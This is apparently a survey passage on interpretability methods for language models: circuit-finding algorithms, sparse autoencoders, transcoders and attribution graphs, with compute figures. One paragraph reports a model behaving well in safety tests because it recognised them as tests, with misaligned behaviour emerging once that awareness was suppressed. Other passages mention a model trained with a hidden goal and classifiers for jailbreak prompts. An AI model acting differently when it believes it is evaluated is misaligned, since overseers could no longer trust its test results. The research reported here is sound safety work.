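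A circuit that describes the model should also make the same mistakes. In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) trained Edge Pruning circuits of about 260 edges on indirect object identification. When averages replaced the removed values, the circuits agreed with GPT-2 Small on 98% of the prompts it gets right, but on only 11.4% of those it gets wrong. Using corrupted values instead raised agreement on the prompts it gets wrong to 17.6%. The KL loss covers mistakes, but the model made only 225 on 26,000 prompts in one of the paper's test sets, so they have little influence on an average.

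### Starting from gradient scores

Bhaskar and colleagues had suggested running a fast method such as EAP before Edge Pruning. *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework* (Gu, Nair and colleagues, 2025) did this for indirect object identification in GPT-2 Small. Its method, HAP, uses EAP to discard the lowest-scoring edges and to set the starting values of the masks on the rest, then trains those masks as Edge Pruning does. The circuits kept about 6% of the edges.

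| Method | Time | KL | Logit difference | Match with the manual circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 4 s | – | 3.13 | 0.698 |
| Edge Pruning | 2,921 s | 0.190 | 3.48 | 0.772 |
| HAP | 1,579 s | 0.188 | 3.42 | 0.759 |

HAP took 46% less time than Edge Pruning and was about as faithful. As with EAP followed by ACDC, the second step can't restore an edge that the first wrongly discarded, so Gu and colleagues set a very low threshold. HAP kept four heads that stop the model from copying the repeated name. EAP lost some of these heads when used alone to find a small circuit. Gu and colleagues tested only this one task and model, so the results don't show whether the time saving would hold for a model like CodeLlama-13B, where it would matter most.

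Mondorf, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, kept all edges and used EAP-IG scores only as starting values for the masks, which they then trained for 1,000 steps. They reported CPR, which averages faithfulness over circuits of different sizes and rewards circuits that do the task better than the full model, and CMD, which measures how far the circuits' faithfulness is from 1, so lower is better. Across three combinations of model and task, training the masks raised the average CPR from 1.59 to 1.75 but worsened CMD from 0.03 to 0.04. Nearly all of the gain in CPR came from indirect object identification in GPT-2 Small.

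*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) describes CMD as the more useful measure for explaining what a model does. By that measure, the extra training did not improve on EAP-IG. Averaging the trained masks with three kinds of gradient score gave the highest CPR, 1.83, and brought CMD back to 0.03.

### Masks on nodes

Haider and colleagues avoid the memory problem by putting masks on nodes instead of edges. A masked node sends the same blend of clean and corrupted values to every receiver, so the model doesn't need a separate input for each receiver. Their masks cover whole layers, heads and single neurons, about 55,000 in GPT-2 Small.

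| Method | Time | Peak memory | KL, indirect objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 21 s | 72.8 GB | 2.447 |
| Edge Pruning | 2,756 s | 33.4 GB | 0.169 |
| Node masks | 350 s | 6.3 GB | 0.466 |

EAP's memory use is so high only because the program loaded the whole dataset as a single batch. The times for EAP and Edge Pruning are identical to those in the paper by Bhaskar and colleagues, so they probably come from it, and the node masks may have been timed on different hardware.

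Node masks match the model's predictions less closely than Edge Pruning does, although accuracy is about the same (96% and 95%). They also do not show which of the remaining nodes pass information to each other. However, they can remove single neurons, and they made it possible to search the 8-billion-parameter model Llama-3.1-8B for circuits on one 40-gigabyte GPU.

### Changing the model or reusing the search

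Other researchers have changed the model so that its circuits are smaller. At OpenAI, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues trained models in which most weights are zero, then used learned node masks to extract circuits (*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, 2025). These were about 16 times smaller than circuits in ordinary models with the same training loss. One of them, which closes a string with the right type of quotation mark, has 12 nodes and 9 edges. But such models are very inefficient to train and run, and Gao and colleagues do not expect them to match the best ordinary models.

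*Circuit Condensation* (Senthil Kumar, 2026) starts from an existing model. Each round removes the edges with the lowest gradient scores, then trains a small set of added weights to make the remaining circuit match the original model's predictions. If accuracy or general language ability falls too far, the program undoes the round. The circuits were smaller than those of EAP-IG in 30 of 32 combinations of task and model, by a factor of eight on average. Without the added weights, the same search found larger circuits in 29 of the 32, so most of the reduction comes from changing the model. Because the circuit belongs to the altered model, separate checks are needed to determine how well it describes the original.

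All these methods start a new search for every model and task. In *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?*, Tan, Maynard and colleagues (2026) trained one neural network on known circuits to predict which edges belong to the circuit in unseen cases. On 16 such cases it reached a median AUC of 0.946, comparable to methods that search each case separately. The test covered only small transformers built to contain a known circuit. Ordinary language models have no circuits known with that certainty, so there is no equivalent training data for them.

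## Sparse autoencoders, 2023 to 2026

All the searches described so far choose among attention heads, MLP layers or neurons. These parts often have no single meaning, so even a fast search can return a circuit that nobody can interpret. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) replace these parts with features. An SAE is a small network that rewrites a model's activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Researchers adopted SAEs mainly because neurons were hard to interpret, not to save compute.

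### Neurons with several meanings

*Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests (messages from web browsers to servers) and Korean text. A researcher who finds such a neuron in a circuit does not know which of these the model is using.

One possible cause is superposition. According to this hypothesis, a model represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction in activation space. For example, two neurons can represent three features with directions 120 degrees apart: (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87). The first neuron then responds to all three features and the second to two of them. This works as long as features are sparse, meaning few are active at once. If the first two are active together, their directions add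 up to (0.5, 0.87), which is the opposite of the third.

Bricken and colleagues at Anthropic first tried to train models without superposition, but the models' neurons still had several meanings. A simple example shows why. Suppose a model has one neuron, which is either on or off, and four equally common features each predict a different next token. If the neuron fires only for the first feature, the average loss is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If it fires for the first two, the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69, so the model predicts better when the neuron is ambiguous.

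Bricken and colleagues turned to finding the feature directions in an ordinary trained model, a problem known as sparse dictionary learning. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) started from the same hypothesis and independently arrived at the same method. Bricken and colleagues tried several classic algorithms before choosing the autoencoder, partly because it can handle very large datasets. They also worried that a more powerful algorithm might recover features that the model itself cannot access. Compute therefore influenced their choice of algorithm, but not their decision to look for features.

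### An encoder, a decoder and a penalty

The autoencoder takes an activation vector $x$ of $d$ numbers, such as the residual stream at one token, and computes

$$f = \text{ReLU}(W_{enc}(x - b_{dec}) + b_{enc}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{dec} f + b_{dec}$$

The encoder matrix $W_{enc}$ turns $x$ into $m$ feature activations $f$, where $m$ is usually much larger than $d$. ReLU sets negative values to zero. Each column of the decoder matrix $W_{dec}$ is one feature's direction, and the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ is the sum of these directions weighted by $f$. The offsets $b_{enc}$ and $b_{dec}$ are trainable.

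In the two-neuron example, an autoencoder could use the three directions for both matrices and set the offsets to zero. If only the first feature is active, the encoder computes 1, −0.5 and −0.5, ReLU sets the negative values to zero, and the reconstruction is exact. If the first two features are both active, the encoder computes 0.5, 0.5 and −1, and the reconstruction is half as long as the original vector.

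Training minimises

$$L = \|x - \hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i$$

The first term penalises reconstruction error. The second, called the L1 penalty, penalises feature activity, so that most features stay at zero. A larger $\lambda$ gives fewer active features and a worse reconstruction.

The L1 penalty also shrinks the activations of features that should be active. If a single feature has a true activation of 1, the loss is lowest at $1 - \lambda/2$, so a $\lambda$ of 0.4 reduces the activation to 0.8. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour et al., 2024) avoids this with TopK, which keeps the $k$ largest activations for each token, sets the rest to zero and needs no penalty. JumpReLU instead gives each feature its own trainable threshold. It leaves activations above the threshold unchanged and sets those below it to zero, and its penalty depends on how many features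 are active. Unlike TopK, it can use more features for some tokens than for others.

The training loop has the following steps.

1. Run the language model on a large body of text and save the activation vector for each token.
2. Shuffle the vectors, so that a batch does not consist of neighbouring tokens.
3. Take a batch, typically several thousand vectors, and compute the features, the reconstructions and the loss.
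4. Compute the gradients and adjust the two matrices and the offsets.
5. Rescale each feature's direction to length 1, then continue with the next batch.

Without the rescaling, training could halve all activations and double the length of all directions, which would halve the L1 penalty without changing the reconstruction.

### Twelve operations per weight pair

Almost all the arithmetic in steps 3 and 4 is multiplication by $d \times m$ matrices. Each multiplication takes $2dm$ operations per token. The forward pass has two, one for the encoder and one for the decoder. The backward pass takes about twice as many operations as the forward pass, for a total of about $12dm$ per token.

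Gao and colleagues reduced this computation by exploiting sparsity. Only the first of the six matrix products, which the encoder uses to find the few active features, involves the whole dictionary. The other five use only those features, so the computation falls by a factor approaching six.

Even without this saving, training sparse autoencoders uses the hardware efficiently. In *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) trained an autoencoder with about 131,000 features on eight of Google's TPU v3 chips and reached 50.8% of the chips' rated speed.

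### One autoencoder against one ACDC search

In GPT-2 Small, the residual stream has 768 numbers per token. Training an autoencoder with 32 times as many features (24,576) takes 12 × 768 × 24,576, or about 226 million, operations per token. Running GPT-2 Small to produce the activations adds another 170 million. Training on a billion tokens therefore takes about 4.0 × 10¹⁷ operations.

The ACDC search that Bhaskar and colleagues timed needed up to 32,491 tests, each on 200 prompts. If each prompt has 15 tokens, that is about 1.7 × 10¹⁶ operations, or 1/24 as many as the autoencoder needs. The table compares the two on one H100 and assumes that autoencoder training runs at half the chip's rated speed, which is roughly what Lieberum and colleagues achieved on their chips.

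| | Operations | Time at rated speed | Time in practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| One ACDC search | 1.7 × 10¹⁶ | 17 seconds | 5.2 hours (measured) |
| One autoencoder | 4.0 × 10¹⁷ | 7 minutes | 13 minutes (estimated) |
| 36 autoencoders | 8.3 × 10¹⁸ | 2.3 hours | 4.7 hours (estimated) |

The last row covers 36 autoencoders, one each for the attention output, the MLP output and the residual stream in each of the 12 layers. All 36 can use activations from the same run of the model. The estimates are optimistic for 32-bit training, which is slower than the rated speed, but a single autoencoder would finish before ACDC even at 3% of the rated speed.

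The difference comes from how fully each method uses the GPU. A training step consists of a few large matrix multiplications, which keep a GPU busy, whereas an ACDC test consists of many small operations that leave it mostly idle, so faster ACDC code would narrow the gap. Training takes more steps and more arithmetic per step. With batches of 4,096 tokens, it takes about 244,000 steps, more than seven times the number of ACDC tests, and each step requires about 0.9 trillion operations, compared with 0.5 trillion for an ACDC test.

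ACDC also needs a new search for every circuit, so finding a hundred circuits would take about three weeks. One set of autoencoders can be reused for any number of behaviours, but it only supplies the nodes, and finding a circuit among its features still takes a search for each behaviour.

Gradient methods such as EAP had already eliminated most of the compute needed to find circuits of heads and MLP layers, so a researcher who only wanted to save compute had no reason to train an autoencoder.

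### From 512 neurons to GPT-4

Bricken and colleagues studied a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons. They trained autoencoders with between 512 and 131,072 features on 8 billion activation vectors. By the $12dm$ rule, training the 4,096-feature autoencoder that they examined most closely took about 2 × 10¹⁷ operations, and training the largest took about 6 × 10¹⁸. More data made the features subjectively sharper and easier to interpret.

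In May 2024, *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly et al.) applied sparse autoencoders with up to 34 million features to a middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's commercial models. The following month, Gao and colleagues at OpenAI reported an autoencoder with 16 million features, trained on 40 billion tokens of GPT-4 activations. They had to split the autoencoder into 512 parts to train it.

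Gao and colleagues found that on GPT-4, the number of tokens needed to train an autoencoder until its error stops falling grows roughly as $m^{0.65}$, where $m$ is the dictionary size. Compute per token is proportional to $m$, so total compute grows roughly as $m^{1.65}$, and a dictionary ten times as large takes about 45 times as much compute. Larger language models also need larger dictionaries to reach the same error. Gao and colleagues did not have enough compute to train their largest autoencoder until its error stopped falling.

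These projects each trained autoencoders for one place in a model, but tracing a circuit requires them in every layer. Lieberum and colleagues at Google DeepMind published Gemma Scope, a set that covers every layer of the 2- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2 and a few layers of the 27-billion version. It has more than 400 autoencoders, each trained on 4 to 16 billion tokens, or over 2,000 if versions with different sparsity are counted separately.

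Gemma Scope used more than 20% of the compute used to train GPT-3. OpenAI trained GPT-3's 175 billion parameters on about 300 billion tokens, which takes about 3 × 10²³ operations by the $6N$ rule. One H100 running at full speed would need two years to do a fifth of that. Two years is within the earlier estimate of 26 days to nearly eight years for a single ACDC search of CodeLlama-13B.

Storage was a large part of the engineering. The activations for 8 billion tokens at one place in Gemma 2 9B fill about 100 tebibytes, and the project saved about 20 pebibytes in total. Lieberum and colleagues calculated that keeping activations on disk for 10 to 100 days is usually at least ten times cheaper than rerunning the model to recreate them. Reading them back was another bottleneck, because an autoencoder trains so quickly that it needs more than a gibibyte of data per second. Several training runs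 therefore shared each server that read from disk.

Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), the successor to *Gemma Scope*, covers every layer of all five sizes of Gemma 3, up to 27 billion parameters. It reports about 110 petabytes of stored data, five times as much as for the original, and over a trillion trained parameters in total.

In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) also trained some dictionaries that span several layers. If every layer's features can contribute to every later layer, the number of parameters grows with the square of the number of layers, as does the arithmetic in a simple implementation. The researchers used a version of Gao and colleagues' sparse computation to make the arithmetic grow roughly in proportion to the number of layers. They saved more time by starting from autoencoders already trained on single layers.

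### What the reconstruction leaves out

The difference $x - \hat{x}$ is the part of an activation that the features don't explain. To test whether it matters, researchers replace $x$ with $\hat{x}$ while the model runs and measure how much the loss rises. The loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to the actual next token, so a rise of 0.1 means this probability typically falls by about 10%.

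When Gao and colleagues substituted the reconstruction from their largest autoencoder into GPT-4, the loss rose to what they would expect from a model trained with only 10% of GPT-4's compute. The same autoencoder scores 98.2% on a more common measure, which compares the rise in loss with the rise from setting the residual stream to zero. The score is high because zeroing the stream raises the loss so much. For example, if zeroing the stream raises a model's loss from 2.0 to 12.0, an autoencoder that raises it to 2.18 scores 98.2%, although a rise of 0.18 is large for a language model.

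The effect of an error also depends on where it occurs. In Gemma Scope, autoencoders on the residual stream raised the loss more than those on attention or MLP outputs, although all three left a similar share of the variation unexplained. Lieberum and colleagues suggest that this is because later layers get all their information from the residual stream, while any one attention or MLP layer adds only a small part of it. The autoencoders also did worse on multilingual European Parliament proceedings than on the other texts tested, probably because their training data was mostly English.

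Larger dictionaries reduce the error but may not remove it. Gao and colleagues found that their results fit a curve that levels off above zero much better than one that falls to zero. They suggest that activations may contain some unstructured noise, which a sparse dictionary cannot capture.

*The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) instead computes guaranteed bounds on the gap for autoencoders in all 26 layers of Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 3 1B, and finds that the gap widens with depth. The upper and lower bounds are far apart, which the paper attributes to the sudden jump in JumpReLU.

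### Dead, split and missing features

Some features stop activating during training and never recover. Gao and colleagues call a feature dead if it has not activated for 10 million tokens. They report that only 12 million of the 34 million features in Anthropic's largest autoencoder were alive. Ordinary training still computes dead features for every token, so by the end nearly two thirds of that autoencoder's computation was wasted. Bricken and colleagues reset dead features to match inputs that the autoencoder reconstructed badly. Gao and colleagues added a second loss that trains dead features to predict the remaining error, and started each encoder direction parallel to its decoder direction. Only 7% of the features in their largest autoencoder were dead, compared with up to 90% in smaller tests without these measures.

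A live feature may still not be a natural unit. As the dictionary grows, one feature often splits into several more specialised ones, so the number of features depends partly on the dictionary size the researcher chose. The sparsity penalty can also favour features that combine concepts. If "red" and "square" often occur together, a single feature for red squares uses one activation instead of two, even if the model represents colour and shape separately. A larger dictionary may use its extra capacity for such combinations instead of for features that the smaller one missed.

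Training starts from random weights, so two runs on the same data can produce different dictionaries. McDougall and colleagues released versions with different random seeds for some settings, which lets other researchers check whether a finding depends on the run. Bricken and colleagues found similar features in different models and took this as evidence that features are more than a product of one model. Some features in a particular dictionary may still not reappear, and a circuit may depend on one of them.

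### The 2025 dispute over usefulness

Low reconstruction error and readable features do not show that an autoencoder helps with any practical task. Some early studies did succeed at such tasks, such as removing bias from a classifier, but *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) points out that each study examined a single example and that some compared the autoencoder with weak alternatives.

The paper tested autoencoders on probing, which means training a simple classifier to detect a property of the text from the model's activations. Classifiers that used autoencoder features sometimes did better than other methods on individual datasets, but adding them to a collection of standard methods did not consistently improve results. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* reports that early results repeatedly looked promising until the researchers found a stronger method to compare with.

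At Google DeepMind, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested whether features help detect harmful requests. They expected a classifier based on a few meaningful features to pick up fewer accidental patterns than one based on the whole activation vector, and so to work better on unfamiliar prompts. They trained classifiers on about 4,000 prompts to Gemma 2 9B, then tested them on other datasets and on new jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training). Some test prompts paired harmful-looking text with a harmless instruction, such as repeating it in capital letters.

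A linear classifier on the full activations was nearly perfect, even on unfamiliar prompts. A classifier that used one autoencoder feature could not fit the training data. One that used about 20 features did well on familiar prompts but clearly worse on unfamiliar ones. Training the autoencoders further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

The reconstruction was part of the problem. A linear classifier trained on $\hat{x}$ was also significantly worse on unfamiliar prompts than one trained on $x$, which suggests the autoencoder had discarded relevant information. The model may also have no single concept of harmful intent, in which case no individual feature should match it. Smith and colleagues add that the comparison was slightly unfair to autoencoders, because features had helped them find and remove accidental patterns in the data that might otherwise have misled the linear classifier.

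The team decided to give fundamental research on autoencoders a lower priority and suggested that the field had invested too much in them. It based this on its own experiment and on other groups' reports of poor results in removing knowledge from models and steering their behaviour.

In December 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* extended this into a general change of direction. The team would stop trying to reverse-engineer whole networks and would judge methods by their results on concrete tasks. It regretted spending much of 2024 improving the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction error, since nobody knew what a given error implied for practical use. The team also saw no sign that the error would go away.

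Claude Sonnet 4.5 behaved well in Anthropic's safety tests partly because it recognised them as tests. When Anthropic's researchers reduced this awareness by subtracting a direction from the model's activations, the rate of misaligned behaviour rose from 0% to about 8%. The direction that worked best came from one pair of contrasting prompts, not from an autoencoder.

These results mostly concern cases where researchers already know what they are looking for, so they can collect examples and compute a direction from them without a dictionary of millions of features. An autoencoder needs no labels, so researchers can use it to find candidate concepts that nobody had thought to test. DeepMind's team agrees that this is its main strength and lists several discoveries, including features that indicate whether a model can recall facts about a person or thing, and the hidden goal of a model that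 researchers had trained to have one.

A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objected to judging research by its near-term usefulness, arguing that the most important breakthroughs are nearly impossible to justify that way in advance and citing Newton and Darwin. Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability* points out that researchers can observe every weight and activation in a model, so the information needed to understand it is available. Goodfire, an interpretability company, has an interest in that conclusion. Neither argument explains why autoencoders lost to simpler methods on the 2025 tests, but both are reasons not to conclude from those tests that the whole approach has failed.

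### Still in use in 2026

DeepMind continued to work with autoencoders after changing its priorities. *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* came out in the same month as the team's new strategy and presents the dictionaries as a tool for other researchers. McDougall and colleagues write that they are less interested in new architectures than in analysing large circuits and investigating strange behaviour in models. Other groups have continued to develop architectures, and *Rational Sparse Autoencoder* (2026) compares a new one with JumpReLU on Gemma 2 2B.

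Smith and colleagues had also asked whether researchers could train acceptable dictionaries with much less compute. If a dictionary is only a practical tool and not a complete list of the model's true concepts, some loss of quality may be worth the savings in training compute. Circuit analysis also requires compute after the dictionary is trained. The Gemma Scope 2 announcement suggests using dictionaries with about 16,000 features for this work instead of 262,000, because tracing connections among so many features can take a great deal of compute, especially in large models.

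## Circuits made of learned features, 2024 to 2026

Sparse autoencoders supply only the parts of a circuit. Researchers still have to search for the features that belong to it, and there are far more features to search than attention heads and MLP layers.

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) searched for circuits in Pythia-70M, a model with only six layers. They trained 19 autoencoders, one for the embeddings and three for each layer (attention output, MLP output and residual stream). Each autoencoder has 32,768 features, for a total of about 620,000. Most features are inactive on any given prompt, and those inactive in both the clean and the corrupted prompt can be skipped because patching them changes nothing. About 1,900 are active at an average token, so patching each active feature at each position of a six-token prompt would take more than 11,000 runs, compared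 with 324 for patching every head and MLP layer at each position.

On such a small model, 11,000 short runs are feasible, and Marks and colleagues measured exact effects on 30 prompts to check their estimates. Measuring the connections between features is harder, because 11,000 features form about 60 million pairs. The team also wanted circuits for thousands of behaviours, and larger models need dictionaries with millions of features. Finding circuits of features was therefore hardly possible without gradient estimates, which had been only a convenience for finding circuits of heads in GPT-2 small.

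### Features and error terms as nodes

For each activation vector $x$, the autoencoder gives

$$x = \sum_i f_i v_i + b + \varepsilon$$

where $f_i$ is the activation of feature $i$, $v_i$ its direction, $b$ an offset and $\varepsilon$ the error term, meaning whatever the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. Marks and colleagues substitute the right-hand side for $x$ while the model runs. The output stays the same because the two sides are equal, but the features and error terms are now part of the computation, so each can be a node in a circuit. In their autoencoders, the error terms held 1–15% of the variance.

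One backward pass gives the gradient for every feature, because the gradient for $f_i$ is the gradient for $x$ in the direction $v_i$. Attribution patching can therefore estimate the effects of all the features at once.

These estimates were mostly accurate but too low in the first MLP layer and the early residual stream, where Nanda had also had trouble. Marks and colleagues therefore used integrated gradients with ten steps. Components at different depths need separate runs, so this takes roughly 130 forward and backward passes in Pythia-70M. They score an edge by multiplying together the change in the upstream node, the downstream node's response to it, and the metric's response to the downstream node. The circuit consists of the nodes and edges whose scores exceed chosen thresholds.

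### Faithfulness with and without the error terms

The main test was subject–verb agreement in sentences such as "The athlete that the managers like", where the next verb has to match "athlete". Marks and colleagues replaced everything outside the circuit with average values and measured how much of the model's performance remained. They tested circuits only from layer 2 onwards, because earlier nodes respond to specific words and the test sentences contained different words.

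Feature circuits with fewer than 100 nodes accounted for most of the performance, whereas neuron circuits needed about 1,500 nodes to account for half. The comparison favors the feature circuits, as Marks and colleagues acknowledge, because a neuron is a single number, while an error term is a vector that can carry any information the features lack. Performance fell sharply when they removed the error terms from the residual stream, and fell less when they removed those for attention and MLP outputs.

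*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) also points out that the circuits Marks and colleagues interpret are smaller and much less faithful than those in the main test. Their detailed example, which has 86 nodes, contains a plausible algorithm in which some features detect whether the subject is plural and others carry this information past the end of the relative clause. But its faithfulness is 0.21, meaning that it recovers only about a fifth of the behaviour.

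Human raters found the features easier to interpret than neurons. On a scale from 0 to 100, they gave randomly chosen features an average interpretability score of 53 and randomly chosen neurons 33. Features in the agreement circuit averaged 62.

Marks and colleagues also used the features to make a classifier rely less on gender. They trained it to tell professors from nurses on biographies in which all the professors were men and all the nurses were women. On a balanced set of biographies, it predicted profession with 61.9% accuracy and gender with 87.4%, so it had mostly learned gender. A person then examined the 67 features in its circuit and removed 55 that seemed irrelevant to predicting profession. Accuracy rose to 88.5% for profession and fell to 54.0% for gender, close to chance. The same procedure was impossible with neurons because nobody could tell which ones to remove. Exact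 patching would not have solved that problem, even with unlimited compute.

### Replacing an MLP layer

One autoencoder feature can affect another through thousands of neurons in an MLP layer, and the responses of those neurons depend on the prompt. A gradient or a patch therefore describes the connection on one prompt only. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, give the example of a feature for Polish surnames that activates a later feature. Patching reveals the connection, but not whether English surnames would activate the later feature too.

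A transcoder avoids the neurons by standing in for the whole layer. It has an encoder and a decoder like an autoencoder, but training compares its output with the layer's output:

$$TC(x) = W_{dec}\, z + b_{dec}, \qquad z = \text{ReLU}(W_{enc}\, x + b_{enc})$$

$$L = \|\text{MLP}(x) - TC(x)\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i z_i$$

Each feature has an encoder vector $e$, which determines what activates it, and a decoder vector $d$, which it adds to the residual stream. At a single token, feature $i$ contributes

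$$z_i \,(d_i \cdot e_j)$$

to the input of feature $j$ in a later layer. If the dot product is 0.5, a surname feature with an activation of 4 adds 2 to the later feature's input, and one with an activation of 1 adds 0.5. Only the activation depends on the prompt. The dot product comes from the transcoders' weights, so researchers can look up which other features would activate feature $j$ without running the model.

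Dunefsky and colleagues tested this by guessing what features mean without seeing any text that activates them. For one feature, the connections pointed to surnames, years and an opening bracket before a semicolon. They correctly guessed that the feature detects semicolons in academic citations.

On models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, transcoders matched or beat autoencoders in the trade-off between sparsity and loss, although the team had tuned the learning rate only for transcoders. On the Greater-Than task in GPT-2 small, a handful of features from one transcoder recovered most of the model's performance, while doing the same with neurons took far more of them. But even the full transcoder did not recover all of the performance, and one feature made the results worse.

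### Features that write to several layers

Models often repeat the same information layer after layer, because the residual stream grows and the information would otherwise become too small a part of it. When each layer has its own transcoder, every repetition becomes another feature. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", this produced a path of seven features that all represented Copenhagen.

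Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used cross-layer transcoders at Anthropic to shorten such paths. A feature reads from the residual stream at one layer but can write to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. The reconstruction at layer $\ell$ is

$$\hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell' \leq \ell} W_{dec}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

where $a^{\ell'}$ are the activations of the features that read at layer $\ell'$. On a prompt about capital cities, the average path from input to output was 2.3 steps with the cross-layer transcoder and 3.7 with separate ones.

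Shorter paths are easier to read, but they may not exist in the original model. If the model passes information about Copenhagen through several layers, with features for Copenhagen and Denmark reinforcing each other, a cross-layer feature hides this.

### Making the effects linear

A transformer's MLP layers, attention weights and normalisation are all nonlinear functions of their inputs. Ameisen and colleagues remove these nonlinearities for one prompt at a time.

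1. Run the original model on the prompt, and store its attention weights, normalisation factors and MLP outputs.
2. Replace each MLP output with the transcoder's reconstruction.
3. Add the difference between the real output and the reconstruction at each layer and token. This constant is called an error node.
4. Fix the attention weights at their stored values. The output of each head is then a weighted sum of its inputs, with weights that no longer change.
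5. Fix the normalisation factors too, so that normalisation only divides by a constant.

The result is the local replacement model. Its only remaining nonlinearity is the threshold at which each feature becomes active. An attribution graph shows the direct effects between its active features, along with the prompt's tokens, the error nodes and the output. The edge from feature $s$ to feature $t$ is

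$$A_{s \to t} = a_s \sum_{\ell} (d_s^{\ell})^{\top} J^{\ell} e_t$$

where $a_s$ is the activation of $s$, $d_s^{\ell}$ the vector it writes at layer $\ell$, and $e_t$ the encoder vector of $t$. $J^{\ell}$ is the linear map from layer $\ell$ to the input of $t$, through all the fixed heads and the residual stream. All the edges into $t$ add up to its input before the threshold.

Suppose a "Texas" feature with an activation of 3 reaches a later feature through one attention head. The head gives its token a weight of 0.8, the normalisation factor is 2, and the two vectors contribute a factor of 1.5. The edge is then 3 × 0.8 × 1.5 / 2 = 1.8, and doubling the activation would double the edge to 3.6. Because this relationship is linear, a gradient describes it exactly, and the edge has none of the approximation error that affects attribution patching.

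In the original model, doubling the activation might also reduce the attention weight to 0.6 and raise the normalisation factor to 2.2. The effect would then be 6 × 0.6 × 1.5 / 2.2, or about 2.5. The calculation is exact for the substitute, which only approximates the original.

### How good is the substitute?

The local replacement model always gives the same output as the original model on the prompt it was built for, because the error nodes make up any difference. This match is not evidence that the transcoder is good, since the outputs would still match if the transcoder output only zeros and the error nodes supplied every MLP output.

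Ameisen and colleagues therefore also ran the transcoder without error nodes or fixed attention. A cross-layer transcoder with 10 million features, trained on an 18-layer research model, predicted the same top token as the model on 50% of prompts. The test used prompts that the model completed correctly but with less than 80% confidence, so the match would probably be better on easier text. The transcoder's average reconstruction error was 11.5%, compared with 21.7% for a transcoder with 30 million features for Claude 3.5 Haiku, then one of Anthropic's commercial models.

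Two scores measure how much a graph depends on error nodes. The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that starts at the prompt's tokens rather than at error nodes. The completeness score is the share of the nodes' inputs that comes from features and tokens, with more weight on influential nodes. For the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which the model completes with "telephone", the scores were as follows.

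| Substitute | Replacement score | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-layer transcoder | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| Separate transcoder for each layer | 0.37 | 0.78 |

Even with the cross-layer transcoder, 39% of the influence started at error nodes, which have no inputs and no interpretation. The replacement score is lower than the completeness score because losses compound along a path. If features and tokens supply 80% of each node's input, a path of two steps keeps 64% and a path of four steps keeps 41%. This is probably also why the shorter paths of cross-layer transcoders improve the replacement score much more than the completeness score.

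A researcher sees only part of this graph, because even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. The default pruning removes about 90% of the nodes and reduces the behaviour the graph explains by about 20%.

### Interventions on the original model

Since a graph describes the substitute model, Ameisen and colleagues treat it as a set of hypotheses to test on the original model. For 20 prompts, they switched off each feature in the graph, one at a time, and measured how the activations of later features changed in the original model. The rank correlation between these changes and the influence predicted by the graph was 0.72.

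The method guarantees part of this agreement. The experiment holds the MLP outputs at preset values up to a chosen layer and keeps the attention weights fixed, so direct effects on features up to that layer have to match the graph. Agreement is informative only in later layers and in the output.

In a stricter test, Ameisen and colleagues made the same change in the original model and in the local replacement model, and compared the results. One layer later, the changes pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the normalised squared error was already about 0.4. The differences grew from layer to layer, especially in the size of the effects. They suspect that the fixed normalisation factors are the cause. The attention weights were fixed in both models, so the test did not measure the error from freezing them.

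The case studies of Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) give more direct evidence. In one, Haiku completed the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". The graph had a path from "Dallas" to "Texas" to "say Austin", and a more direct one. When the researchers suppressed the "Texas" features and activated "California" features from another prompt, Haiku answered "Sacramento".

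*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) argues that such a test is partly independent of the substitute, because Haiku produces the answer even though the features come from the transcoder. A graph that misrepresented Haiku's computation would therefore tend to predict effects that don't occur.

Other interventions matched the graphs only roughly. For "36+59=", the graph had separate paths for the last digit and the approximate size of the sum. Suppressing the features for the 6 changed Haiku's answer from 95 to 98, as if it had added 9 and 9 but kept the right tens digit. By the same logic, suppressing the features for the 9 should have given 92, but Haiku answered 91. The researchers often had to push features well below zero to change the output, and they usually chose the range of layers with the largest effect. These tests are good evidence that a group of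 features has some role in the answer, but much weaker evidence for individual edges.

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that they got satisfying insight from the graphs for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published examples come from that quarter.

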